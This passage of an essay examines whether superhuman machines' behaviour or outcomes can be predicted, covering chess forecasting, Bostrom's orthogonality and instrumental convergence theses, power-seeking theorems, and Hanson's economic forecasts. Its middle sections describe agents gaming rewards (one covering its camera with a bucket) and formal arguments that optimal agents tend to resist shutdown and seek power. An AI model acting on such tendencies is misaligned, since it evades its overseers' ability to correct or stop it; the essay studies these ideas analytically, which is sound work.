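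E[V(z) | Deep Blue plays z] = E[V(z) | V(z) > V(y) for every other move y]

E[V(z) | RandomBlue plays z] = E[V(z)]

For a move that looked bad, the first quantity is usually much higher than the second. A single choice makes little difference to what the observer expects beforehand (62 per cent against 57), but a game contains many. Over 40 separate choices like this one, RandomBlue would have about a one in seven chance of avoiding every blunder, while Deep Blue would avoid them all.

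Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) contains an earlier version of this example, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue and Yudkowsky supplying the guesses. He wrote that the randomised player would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would. Readers objected that if he was sure Kasparov would never make a particular move, he should have given it no chance, and then the randomised player wouldn't make it either. That is correct, but there are many moves a weak player can't be sure about. The observer in the example above is right to give the sacrifice 5 per cent, because about one such sacrifice in twenty is brilliant.

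Another reader suggested letting Kasparov assign probabilities to his own moves, and thought the resulting random player would be extremely strong. The contrast between Deep Blue and RandomBlue therefore depends on how much worse the observer is than the player he is watching. If the observer could see the best move in every position, Deep Blue and RandomBlue would play equally well. At the other extreme, Arbital points out that an observer who knows nothing can give each of 20 legal moves a 5 per cent chance and still be well calibrated, since one in twenty of his predictions will come true. A RandomBlue built from those probabilities would be equally likely to play any legal move, however bad.

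### Forty moves and one result

Suppose an observer guesses each of a strong player's moves correctly half the time. That is a respectable rate. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams made up of different chess engines, a player has over 30 available moves per turn on average, so blind guessing would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The same study reports that Maia, an engine that imitates human players, matches human moves with an accuracy of just "over 50%". If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is (1/2)^40, about one in a trillion. Even with 90 per cent accuracy, the chance is only about 1.5 per cent.

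The result of the game is a much easier matter. Chess players have Elo ratings, which measure their strength from past results. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a difference of 800 points this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An average of 0.99 could mean 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games. The observer who has practically no chance of writing out the game in advance can write down the winner and expect to be right almost every time. He needs only the two ratings and doesn't have to know how the pieces move.

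Yudkowsky uses Kasparov to make the same point without ratings. He imagines a match against a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, and admits that he can't tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either player would make the best move he himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it leads him to expect that Kasparov will win, and the result can prove him wrong.

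With training, experts can also get better at predicting the moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted unfamiliar ideas from the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They found positions that illustrated these ideas and asked four grandmasters to choose a move in each. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choice in 0 to 38 per cent of the positions. After studying AlphaZero's calculations, they matched it in 42 to 58 per cent of new positions based on the same ideas.

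Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so the smallest improvement, from 38 to 44 per cent, means one more puzzle solved. The new positions may also have been easier, and no comparison group attempted them without the lessons. Still, all four grandmasters improved, which suggests that people can learn to foresee some of a superior player's moves. They remain far from foreseeing a whole game, because at 58 per cent a move, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is about one in three billion.

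### Strategies nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. Whether an agent fits this description depends on who is observing it and where it can act. A novice can't predict a strong chess program's moves or imagine everything it might do on the board, but he knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

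The novice can safely rule this out only if the program really is confined to the board. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Tic-tac-toe has few possibilities and we know them all, but the computer playing it is part of a much more complicated world.

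An agent can also be uncontainable without being clever. Yudkowsky allows for an AI that searches for strategies where humans have difficulty looking, and still does worse than they do. Yampolskiy suggests a simple heuristic of estimating how much an agent will surprise us from how much more intelligent it is. The heuristic fails for a player who moves at random, since he will constantly surprise a competent opponent and still lose. We need to look at the results to know whether surprising behaviour comes from a superior mind.

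In the more extreme case, strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that we don't know, and we couldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He might well understand a plan to bring cold water from the river and run it over the surfaces inside. But if he saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or demonstration, he would have no reason to think it would work, because he wouldn't know how a fluid can carry heat out of a room as it evaporates and condenses.

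AlphaZero's chess was not hidden in this strong sense, at least in the cases that Schut and colleagues describe in detail. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn's new position.

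If the eleventh-century observer knew that visitors from our time wanted a cool house and were good at getting what they wanted, he could still predict that the house would become cool. But he wouldn't predict the power station that supplies the air conditioner, or the hot air that the air conditioner blows into the street. A forecast based on a goal covers only what the goal includes, and the other effects may matter more to the neighbours. Similarly, Yampolskiy thinks that of the infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, the great majority are unsafe or otherwise undesirable.

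### What the forecast needs

To predict an outcome in this way, we have to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written the criterion it used to choose its moves. Where nobody knows the goal, Arbital suggests looking for a short description of what the agent's past actions have brought about, and treating that as a likely goal. This can mislead, because different goals often lead to the same results for a while. Someone who drives to the airport every Friday may be giving lifts to friends or may work there, and would stop going when the friends moved away only in the first case. Yampolskiy adds that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better. Forecasting what a superhuman machine will bring about therefore depends on how anyone might learn its goals, which is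 a further question.

Predicting the outcome also requires a large gap in skill between the players. In Arbital's example, this gap is easy to confuse with the gap between Deep Blue and the observer, because the observer is also Deep Blue's opponent. If he watches Deep Blue play somebody else, his own weakness makes the moves hard to predict, but the other player's weakness makes the result easy to predict. The outcome also depends on starting resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal had a rating of about 1100, which gave him a nominal chance of roughly one in a million against Stockfish, but he won about 90 per cent of the games when Stockfish started without its queen. He won about half when it started without two bishops, and about 2 per cent when it started without a rook.

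A reader of titotal's essay on LessWrong doubted that skill decides single contests in the real world as it does in chess. The reader argued that small unknown details can grow into large effects, so a more intelligent agent might do better only on average over a long time. Even a very clever agent, for example, would find it hard to forecast next year's weather better than anyone else. Chess has no such hidden details, which makes it an unusually favourable case for the outcome view.

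A forecaster can also misjudge whether the agent can do the task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence (2026)* describes a test in which an AI agent estimates the probability that another agent, built on the same underlying model, will complete a task such as fixing a bug in a program. Like the airport passenger, the first agent is forecasting the outcome of a long series of steps. Its forecasts were overconfident. Because both agents used the same model, the test did not cover forecasts about a superior mind.

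Finally, we must be able to describe the outcome in advance. The rules of chess define which final positions count as wins, so "Kasparov wins" is a definite prediction even though it covers a huge number of positions. A broad description is safer to predict but leaves more open. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence (2026)* measures how much it leaves open with H(S, A | S′), the uncertainty that remains about an agent's internal state S and action A once the outcome S′ is known. Suppose the friend driving to the airport could take any of 64 equally likely routes, and ignore his state of mind. Learning that the car has arrived still leaves 6 bits of uncertainty about the route, as much as six coin tosses. A passenger who was 99 per cent sure of arriving had only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the car would arrive.

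### Many players and no agreed score

A machine civilisation would probably meet these conditions less well than a chess program does. It would have many agents, and knowing what each of them wanted wouldn't be enough to predict the outcome, because their combined actions might produce something that none of them wanted. For example, we can be fairly sure that most drivers in a city will get to work on a weekday morning, but we can't infer from this where traffic jams will form, because no driver intends to cause one.

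The gap in skill might also disappear, because superhuman machines would be far ahead of us but not necessarily of one another. The Elo formula gives two players with the same rating an expected score of 0.5 each, so a person watching two copies of Deep Blue play each other can foresee neither the moves nor the winner. Similarly, we might predict that humans would lose a contest with the machines, but not which machines would win a contest among themselves. If one machine were much stronger than all the others together, we could again treat the civilisation as a single player, and the forecast would depend on what that machine wanted. If minds can merge and divide, as Vinge expected, we might not even be able to identify the players.

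A civilisation also has no agreed measure of success. A forecaster can choose an outcome to measure, such as how much energy the machines use or whether any humans are still alive, but the machines' skill helps him predict it only if they are trying to bring it about or prevent it. They might all want energy for their different purposes, in which case their skill would help him predict how much they use. He couldn't predict much of their culture this way, because skill at getting what they want doesn't favour one of several equally good conventions over another.

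## The view that aims make superior minds predictable

If a skilled agent usually gets what it wants, then someone who knew what superhuman machines wanted could predict a good deal about their world. Bostrom drew this conclusion in Hanson's 1998 debate, where he argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or turn into them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. The minds will then have the technology to make the world fit their values. On this view, an agent's surroundings become easier to predict as the agent gets more powerful, because less stands in the way of what it wants. For example, someone who knew a billionaire's taste could predict more about his house than someone who knew a castaway's taste could predict about his hut, because the castaway has to build with whatever washes up on the beach.

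### The track hypothesis

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) called his version of this idea the track hypothesis. He pictured a space of every possible arrangement of the universe's artefacts, and a civilisation moving through it as it builds things. A track is a course of development that a civilisation is unlikely to leave without outside interference. It leads to an attractor, a final state that civilisations reach from many different starting points. The hypothesis is that civilisations roughly like ours will end up on a single track, or on one of a few.

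In Bostrom's deliberately silly example, one of two religions, A or B, eventually appears in every civilisation like ours, and either would inspire enough zeal to take over. The winner uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its believers and gain new ones, then turns as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of "Deo A" or "Deo B". A forecaster who knew all this could predict the centrifuges long before anyone built them, but not whether the inscriptions would praise A or B.

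The serious argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Progress gives people more power and a better understanding of what their actions lead to, so the world comes to fit their desires more closely.
2. People also gain the power to change their desires. They will use it to satisfy their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. (A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has one.)
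3. Influential people share only a few desires of the highest level.
4. Each of these desires defines one attractor, and civilisations approach it in much the same way from most starting points.
5. Therefore the future contains only a few tracks.

Bostrom's candidates for the basic values included pleasure, deep or religious experience, reproduction, practical utility such as safety and computing power, and an average of what people now want to want. He added annihilation, which could be a track even if nobody chose it. He didn't commit to any of these and said a full argument would probably need a book.

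There would probably be more than a few attractors. Powerful people who value different things may compromise, and they could reach endlessly many settlements. One that gives 60 per cent of all matter to pleasure and 40 per cent to religious experience leads to a different world from one that splits it evenly.

Bostrom also conceded in 1998 that we might know which value will win and still know little about the future. It would be difficult to imagine such a world from within, and it could be very hard to compute, for example, which physical structure contains the most pleasure. Knowing the aim would then give us a correct but extremely abstract description of the future.

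### Three routes to a forecast

At that time Bostrom expected a superintelligence to share its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He thought one could exist whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. He later took such outcomes more seriously. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he argued that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He also distinguished there three ways of predicting what a superintelligence will try to do.

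One way to predict what a superior mind will do is from its design. Suppose programmers succeed in permanently giving a machine the goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. Before anyone switches it on, we can predict that it will calculate pi, and that the more intelligent it is, the more resourcefully it will do so.

A superior mind's aims might also be predictable if it inherits them from a human template. If somebody uploads a mathematician who loves her children, the copy may love them too, and may still do so after somebody makes it far more intelligent. Bostrom advises caution here, because the uploading or the later improvements could easily corrupt her values.

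The remaining way to predict a machine's behaviour doesn't require knowing its final goal. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a machine's goal is to count grains of sand or make paperclips can still expect it to seek electricity, since it will need power for either. Bostrom calls such reasons convergent instrumental reasons. He thinks they become a better guide to behaviour as machines become more intelligent, because a more intelligent machine is more likely to notice them.

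### Why intelligence doesn't settle the aim

The forecasts from design and inheritance are fragile because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may soon lose its intelligence.

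Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan very well, for instance by getting all his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might be excellent at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

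If the thesis is true, we can't count on a machine's intelligence to correct a goal that its makers got wrong. Bostrom had already described one way for this to happen. People reward a machine with pleasure for solving a physics problem, but the machine can rewire itself, so it switches on the pleasure directly and ignores the problem. Simple programs have found shortcuts of their own. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose programmers rewarded it for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests when it found itself somewhere with plenty of keys. A forecaster who knew only what the programmers wanted would have been wrong about both. Inheritance is no safer, since greater intelligence needn't restore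 a human motive that the copying has damaged. (Whether goals survive when machines modify themselves or build successors is a larger question.)

Critics have tried to show that intelligence and goals are more closely connected than the orthogonality thesis implies. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) concludes from AI models' responses to science-fiction dilemmas that machines naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which would make the paperclip-maker unlikely. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, so typical behaviour can't refute it. Language models also learn from human writing, and their common sense may come from that writing rather than from intelligence alone.

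*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a different argument, that evolution never separates intelligence from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept this about organisms, since he too expected evolved aliens to care about things like food, injury and offspring. He claimed only that an artificial mind need not care about them.

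The philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" can mean either the ability to find means to a given end or a more general ability that might include questioning the end. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the standard argument for AI risk holds despite this objection. The ability to question a goal doesn't determine whether an agent will keep it, because the agent must judge the goal by some standard, and different agents may use different standards.

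### Means that suit almost any end

The idea behind the forecast from convergent reasons is a little older. In *Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification, and that they would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom thought the word misleading, because most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

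In Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five of these, each with exceptions.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy would carry on the work |
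| Keeping the same final goals | The agent's future self will then still pursue what it wants now | Others will make deals only if it changes its goals |
| More intelligence and knowledge | The agent makes better decisions | It already has reliable advice, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials and energy | Developing and learning the technology costs more than it saves |
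| More resources | Nearly every project uses matter, energy or computing power | Rivals have already taken them |

Even a machine with a modest goal can have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. Suppose it estimates the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first inspection raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009 and the third by 0.000009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If using resources has no downside for the machine, it will keep inspecting and acquiring resources for further inspections.

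The assumption about how much effort each inspection takes is important. If that effort is as bad for the machine as a 0.00001 drop in its chance of success, it will stop after two inspections. Bostrom expects expansion to take very little effort for a machine with mature technology and no rivals, since it could start collecting material from other planets by launching a single self-copying probe. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine with poorer technology or one with rivals of similar power. He also doesn't claim to know how a superintelligence would get its resources.

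### Doubts about the framework

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered four challenges to the combined theory. One is that goals can refer to the agent itself, like the desire to be stupid. Another, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that goals may stop making sense once a machine understands physics better. If medieval astronomers had built a machine to keep the heavenly spheres turning, it is unclear what it should have done on discovering that there were no spheres. A third is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, which a superintelligence might discover and obey.

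His last topic was the messiness of human motivation. In an interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Haggstrom on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), he discussed how people often blur final and instrumental goals. Someone may start saving money to travel and end up saving for its own sake. People also vary in how far they pursue the supposedly convergent means. Omohundro cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his theory, but *AI prediction case study 5* argues that we should then count people who lack this desire as evidence against it. Many reject high-powered careers, and some sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures. To save the theory, one has to assume either that superintelligent machines will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that these people would acquire the drives if they were made superintelligent.

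Häggström found none of his four criticisms conclusive, but thought they made the theory's predictions tentative. He also observed that no other framework existed for making such predictions.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. The philosopher Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument that machines will permanently disempower humanity depends on the even stronger claim that many intelligent agents will pursue power to that extreme. A forecast that machines will gather resources can rest on a weaker claim, but it must still be a claim about what machines will do, not just about what would be useful to them.

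Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 that seem to support such a claim. In the simplified form that Thorstad gives, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ at each step and always follows an optimal plan. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

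where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from the best plan that starts there, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only rewards that the agent can still influence, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures open to the agent from one state include a copy of all those open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power on "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any set of rewards and reassign them among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results will favour the state with more options as will favour the other. They also proved that moving towards more options tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can't reach the same states by some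 other action.

For example, suppose a machine can either let people switch it off for good, or carry on and later settle permanently in one of two other states. Its reward depends only on which of the three states it ends in, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off is best for the machine in two of the six possible orders, and carrying on is best in the other four. If it could settle in any of nine other states instead of two, carrying on would be best in nine-tenths of the orders.

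This supports the prediction that machines will tend to resist being switched off. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad shows how much the theorems depend on the way we count states. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If the machine could settle in any of 90 Dreamland states or ten others, a Dreamland state would rank first in nine-tenths of the possible orders, and we should expect most machines to end up there. One can reply that a sensible machine would regard the Dreamland states as much the same. But then its behaviour depends on which differences it cares about, and we can't learn that by counting states. The same problem arose when we assigned equal probabilities to human survival and extinction.

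Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards shows much about what an agent is likely to want. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one, because he didn't acquire his values by shuffling numbers. Training likewise shapes what a machine values, and Thorstad expects even imperfect training to teach a superintelligence that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off. He argues that language models understand morality, and reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about more capable machines, since a machine can know the right answer without caring about it, and what it says in conversation may differ from what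 it does when acting alone.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close some off, for example by leaving the machine with fewer agents to interact with. Such a tendency can also be very slight. If each final option is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, a choice that leaves 11 open will be better than one that leaves 10 others open only 52 per cent of the time.

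Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He wants a more general result than Turner's, so he assumes only that the agent maximises the expected utility of final outcomes. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he assumes that we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, that we can't rule out any set of preferences, and that it does prefer something. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one choice offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might roughly do, the agent will take it with probability 1.

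However, he also proves that no measure of power can predict every choice under these assumptions. In a version of his example with ten possible outcomes, the agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others at about 8 per cent. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should eliminate it, because that guarantees a result it likes, while the alternative gives it a 92 per cent chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance to 25 per cent, because eliminating another outcome would raise it only to 11 per cent. We can't say which choice the machines are more likely to make unless we know whether they like most outcomes or only a few.

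Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting a machine's behaviour when the machine has a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It may be relatively little help in predicting machines in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is risky.

If Thorstad is right about training, a forecaster who has studied how a machine was made needn't treat its goals as random and can go back to predicting its behaviour from its design. Convergence is most useful to a forecaster who knows nothing about the makers, but that forecaster also can't tell whether the machines' goals are easy to satisfy, which Tarsney's result shows can matter.

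### Appetite and culture

Convergent reasons can support a forecast that machines will gather energy and improve their computers, but not a forecast of what they will use the energy for, because the argument sets aside the differences between goals. For example, Religions A and B would need the same metal for their centrifuges, so a forecaster who relied on convergence could predict that both would mine it but couldn't predict their inscriptions.

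Knowing the machines' final goals would help more. Bostrom argued that people who play golf only for fun would have no reason to insist on it if they could get much more fun, without ill effects, by stimulating their brains directly. He also doubted that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual pursuits, since a mind that can attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one. If he is right, machines will drop customs that serve only as means when they find better means, and will reliably keep only those they value for their own sake. But often there is no better means. The British, for example, still drive on the left because switching sides would be expensive and bring them very little benefit.

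Bostrom also suggested that a machine society might be a "functional soup" of software agents that swap memories, download skills and redesign their personalities. It would then make more sense to tell agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. This resembles Vinge's picture of minds that merge and divide, but the goals provide some continuity. Promises seemed meaningless among Vinge's minds, but if an agent had keeping its promises as a final goal, and passed that goal on to every part when it split, we would know that each part would try to keep them. Bostrom thought that agents might deliberately adopt such a goal, and let others verify it, so that potential partners would trust them.

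A culture is harder to predict from its members' aims if those aims can change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a machine might change its own goals in order to cooperate, bargain or threaten more effectively. Others would have to be able to see its goals at least in part, and how they chose to deal with it would influence what it came to want. Under the track hypothesis, one starts with values and works out what sort of world they lead to, but among machines like these the society would also shape the values. A single superintelligence with no rivals would have nobody to bargain with, so its aims would be easier to project. However, it would also have less need of shared conventions, so there might be much less culture to predict.

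## The view that physics, selection and economics set limits we can foresee

Some writers hope to forecast superhuman machines from the limits that physics sets for everyone and from competition within those limits. A shipowner who knew nothing about the people of a distant port could similarly predict that ships needing deeper water than the harbour has won't dock there, and that merchants who lose money every year will eventually go out of business. Because the method doesn't start from the machines' aims, it would be especially useful if those aims kept changing.

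### What no intelligence can do

In Hanson's 1998 debate, Nielsen argued that some results in physics and mathematics limit every intelligence, however great. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Since nobody has found evidence that this is possible, we can be fairly confident that machines on opposite sides of the galaxy will have to wait many thousands of years for each other's replies.

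Nielsen also cited a discovery of 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so known physics may well contain further limits that nobody has noticed yet. (A machine can still copy its ordinary files.)

His example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a logic circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the visible universe. Computer scientists have proved that no conventional program can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers. No one has proved that the limit applies to them, although most computer scientists expect that it does.

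He concluded that people can learn the limits of a future technology without being able to describe it. He also conceded that such limits are arguably not very interesting, so we can work one out to see how much we can learn from it.

### The price of forgetting a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer can't erase information for free. Before the erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The memory now has fewer possible states, which means that its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T the minimum is

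E = k T ln 2

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. A civilisation that captured the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and used all of it to erase bits at that temperature could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Suppose it tried to decrypt a message by testing every possible 256-bit key, and each test erased just one bit. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ keys, so the search would take roughly two trillion times the present age of the universe.

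The civilisation could do more computing with the same energy by running colder. At 30 kelvin each erasure needs a tenth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but a surface gives off only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre. A shell around the Sun that radiated all the Sun's heat at 300 kelvin would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvin it would have to be a hundred times wider, more than five times as far out as Neptune.

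However, none of this shows that the message is safe. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle avoid most erasures by keeping its steps reversible. A quantum computer would need far fewer trials. A superior mind might also find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key. The limit rules out one method, and a forecaster can't list all the others. The proof about Succinct Circuit Value is broader, because it covers every conventional program, including those nobody has thought of. But it concerns only the hardest cases, which the machines may never need to solve.

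### Who ends up at the frontier

We can predict little about what machines would do from physical limits alone. Hanson tried to narrow the possibilities by asking which behaviour would survive competition. In the emails that Finney and colleagues collected, Finney suggested that this reasoning might be an example of how we can draw simple conclusions about minds far beyond ours.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists spreading between "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches N new seeds. If only one seed in A survives a flight of distance x, each colony has N/A successors on average. If T is the time from one landing to the next, the colonists advance at a speed of x/T. At the leading edge of the wave, Hanson argued, we should find the colonists whose strategy solves this problem:

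maximise x/T, provided that N/A ≥ 1

For example, suppose the oases are ten light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. Patient colonists build for 100 years at each oasis and have five surviving successors. Hasty colonists leave after 60 years and have just over one. After 12,000 years the patient colonists have made 100 hops and travelled 1,000 light years, while the hasty ones have made 150 hops and travelled 1,500. There are vastly more patient colonists, but everyone beyond 1,000 light years is descended from hasty ones. The result is the same whether the hasty colonists love exploring, obey a religious duty or have faulty timers.

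Hanson inferred that however many seeds colonists at the very front launch from an oasis, on average only one survives to found a new colony, as with most wild plants. If more than one regularly survived, some colonists could leave earlier or fly further, and pull ahead. He later described life at the front as poor and hard, with little left over for luxuries.

The argument requires colonists with varied or changeable values, enough independence to act on them, and descendants who behave much as they did. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and that the wave travels far enough to sort fast strategies from slow ones. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) added the assumption that technology has largely stopped improving. He estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants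 a million years from now.

The number of generations is especially important because selection works over many of them. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg disagreed. *Relativistic Colonization* reports their argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. *Space races* points out that settlement over such long distances would take few generations, so competition might shape the colonists less. In the extreme case, the first launch would colonise everything within reach, and the values of whoever launched the probes would matter more than selection.

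Even if Hanson is right about the frontier, most of the colonised universe will eventually lie far behind it, and what it is like would depend on the colonists who stay there. Selection works only weakly against colonists who leave a few of their number behind, and Hanson admitted that the behaviour of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary". He also thought it hard to say much about the colonists' music, art, languages or operating systems, or about what kinds of minds they would have. Selection would not favour one song over another, for example, if neither slowed the colonists' ships.

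### Wages among copied minds

Economics offers more detailed forecasts, but for a shorter period. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* supposes that people learn to upload human minds, and then applies standard theories from the physical and social sciences to the result. In his forecast the uploads, or "ems", crowd into a few hot cities, live mostly in virtual reality and work most of the time, because they earn barely enough to keep running.

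The low wages follow from supply and demand. Hanson told Gizmodo that once people can make computers for ems quickly and in large numbers, the wage for a job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs a dollar an hour, and 1,000 copies that each work 10,000 hours share a training cost of 200,000 dollars. Training then adds two cents an hour. If the wage were five dollars an hour, people could profit by making more copies, and they would keep doing so until the wage fell to little more than a dollar.

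Again, the forecast depends on how the ems act collectively as well as on the technology. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves for new jobs, and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. He accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher. He also limits his analysis to an early period when nobody can take emulations apart or merge copies that have diverged, which excludes the fluid selves that Vinge expected. A review of *The Age of Em* (2016) on the blog Bayesian Investor found the book too conservative to deal with later eras, when stranger minds may dominate.

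AI has so far come from training software on data, not from copying brains. Hanson's wage argument may still apply, since it depends on workers being cheap to duplicate. But much of his picture of social life relies on ems having human psychology, so forecasters can't simply apply it to other machines.

### A forecast that telescopes can test

Expansion into space is a good test of this approach because another civilisation may already have done it. If superintelligence usually leads to a sphere of colonies spreading at a large fraction of the speed of light, as Bostrom predicted, and the universe contains civilisations much older than ours, their spheres should already exist, but we see none. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large universe shows no sign of other civilisations.

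Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations are "so weird there's no way to interact with them". Bostrom disagreed, and explicitly used his sphere to argue against this explanation. Strangeness could explain why nobody talks to us, but not why the stars look untouched. A civilisation that used most of a star's energy would have to give that energy off as heat, however strangely it thought. So Vinge's suggestion works only if the strange civilisations also use little energy, hide what they use or live where we haven't looked.

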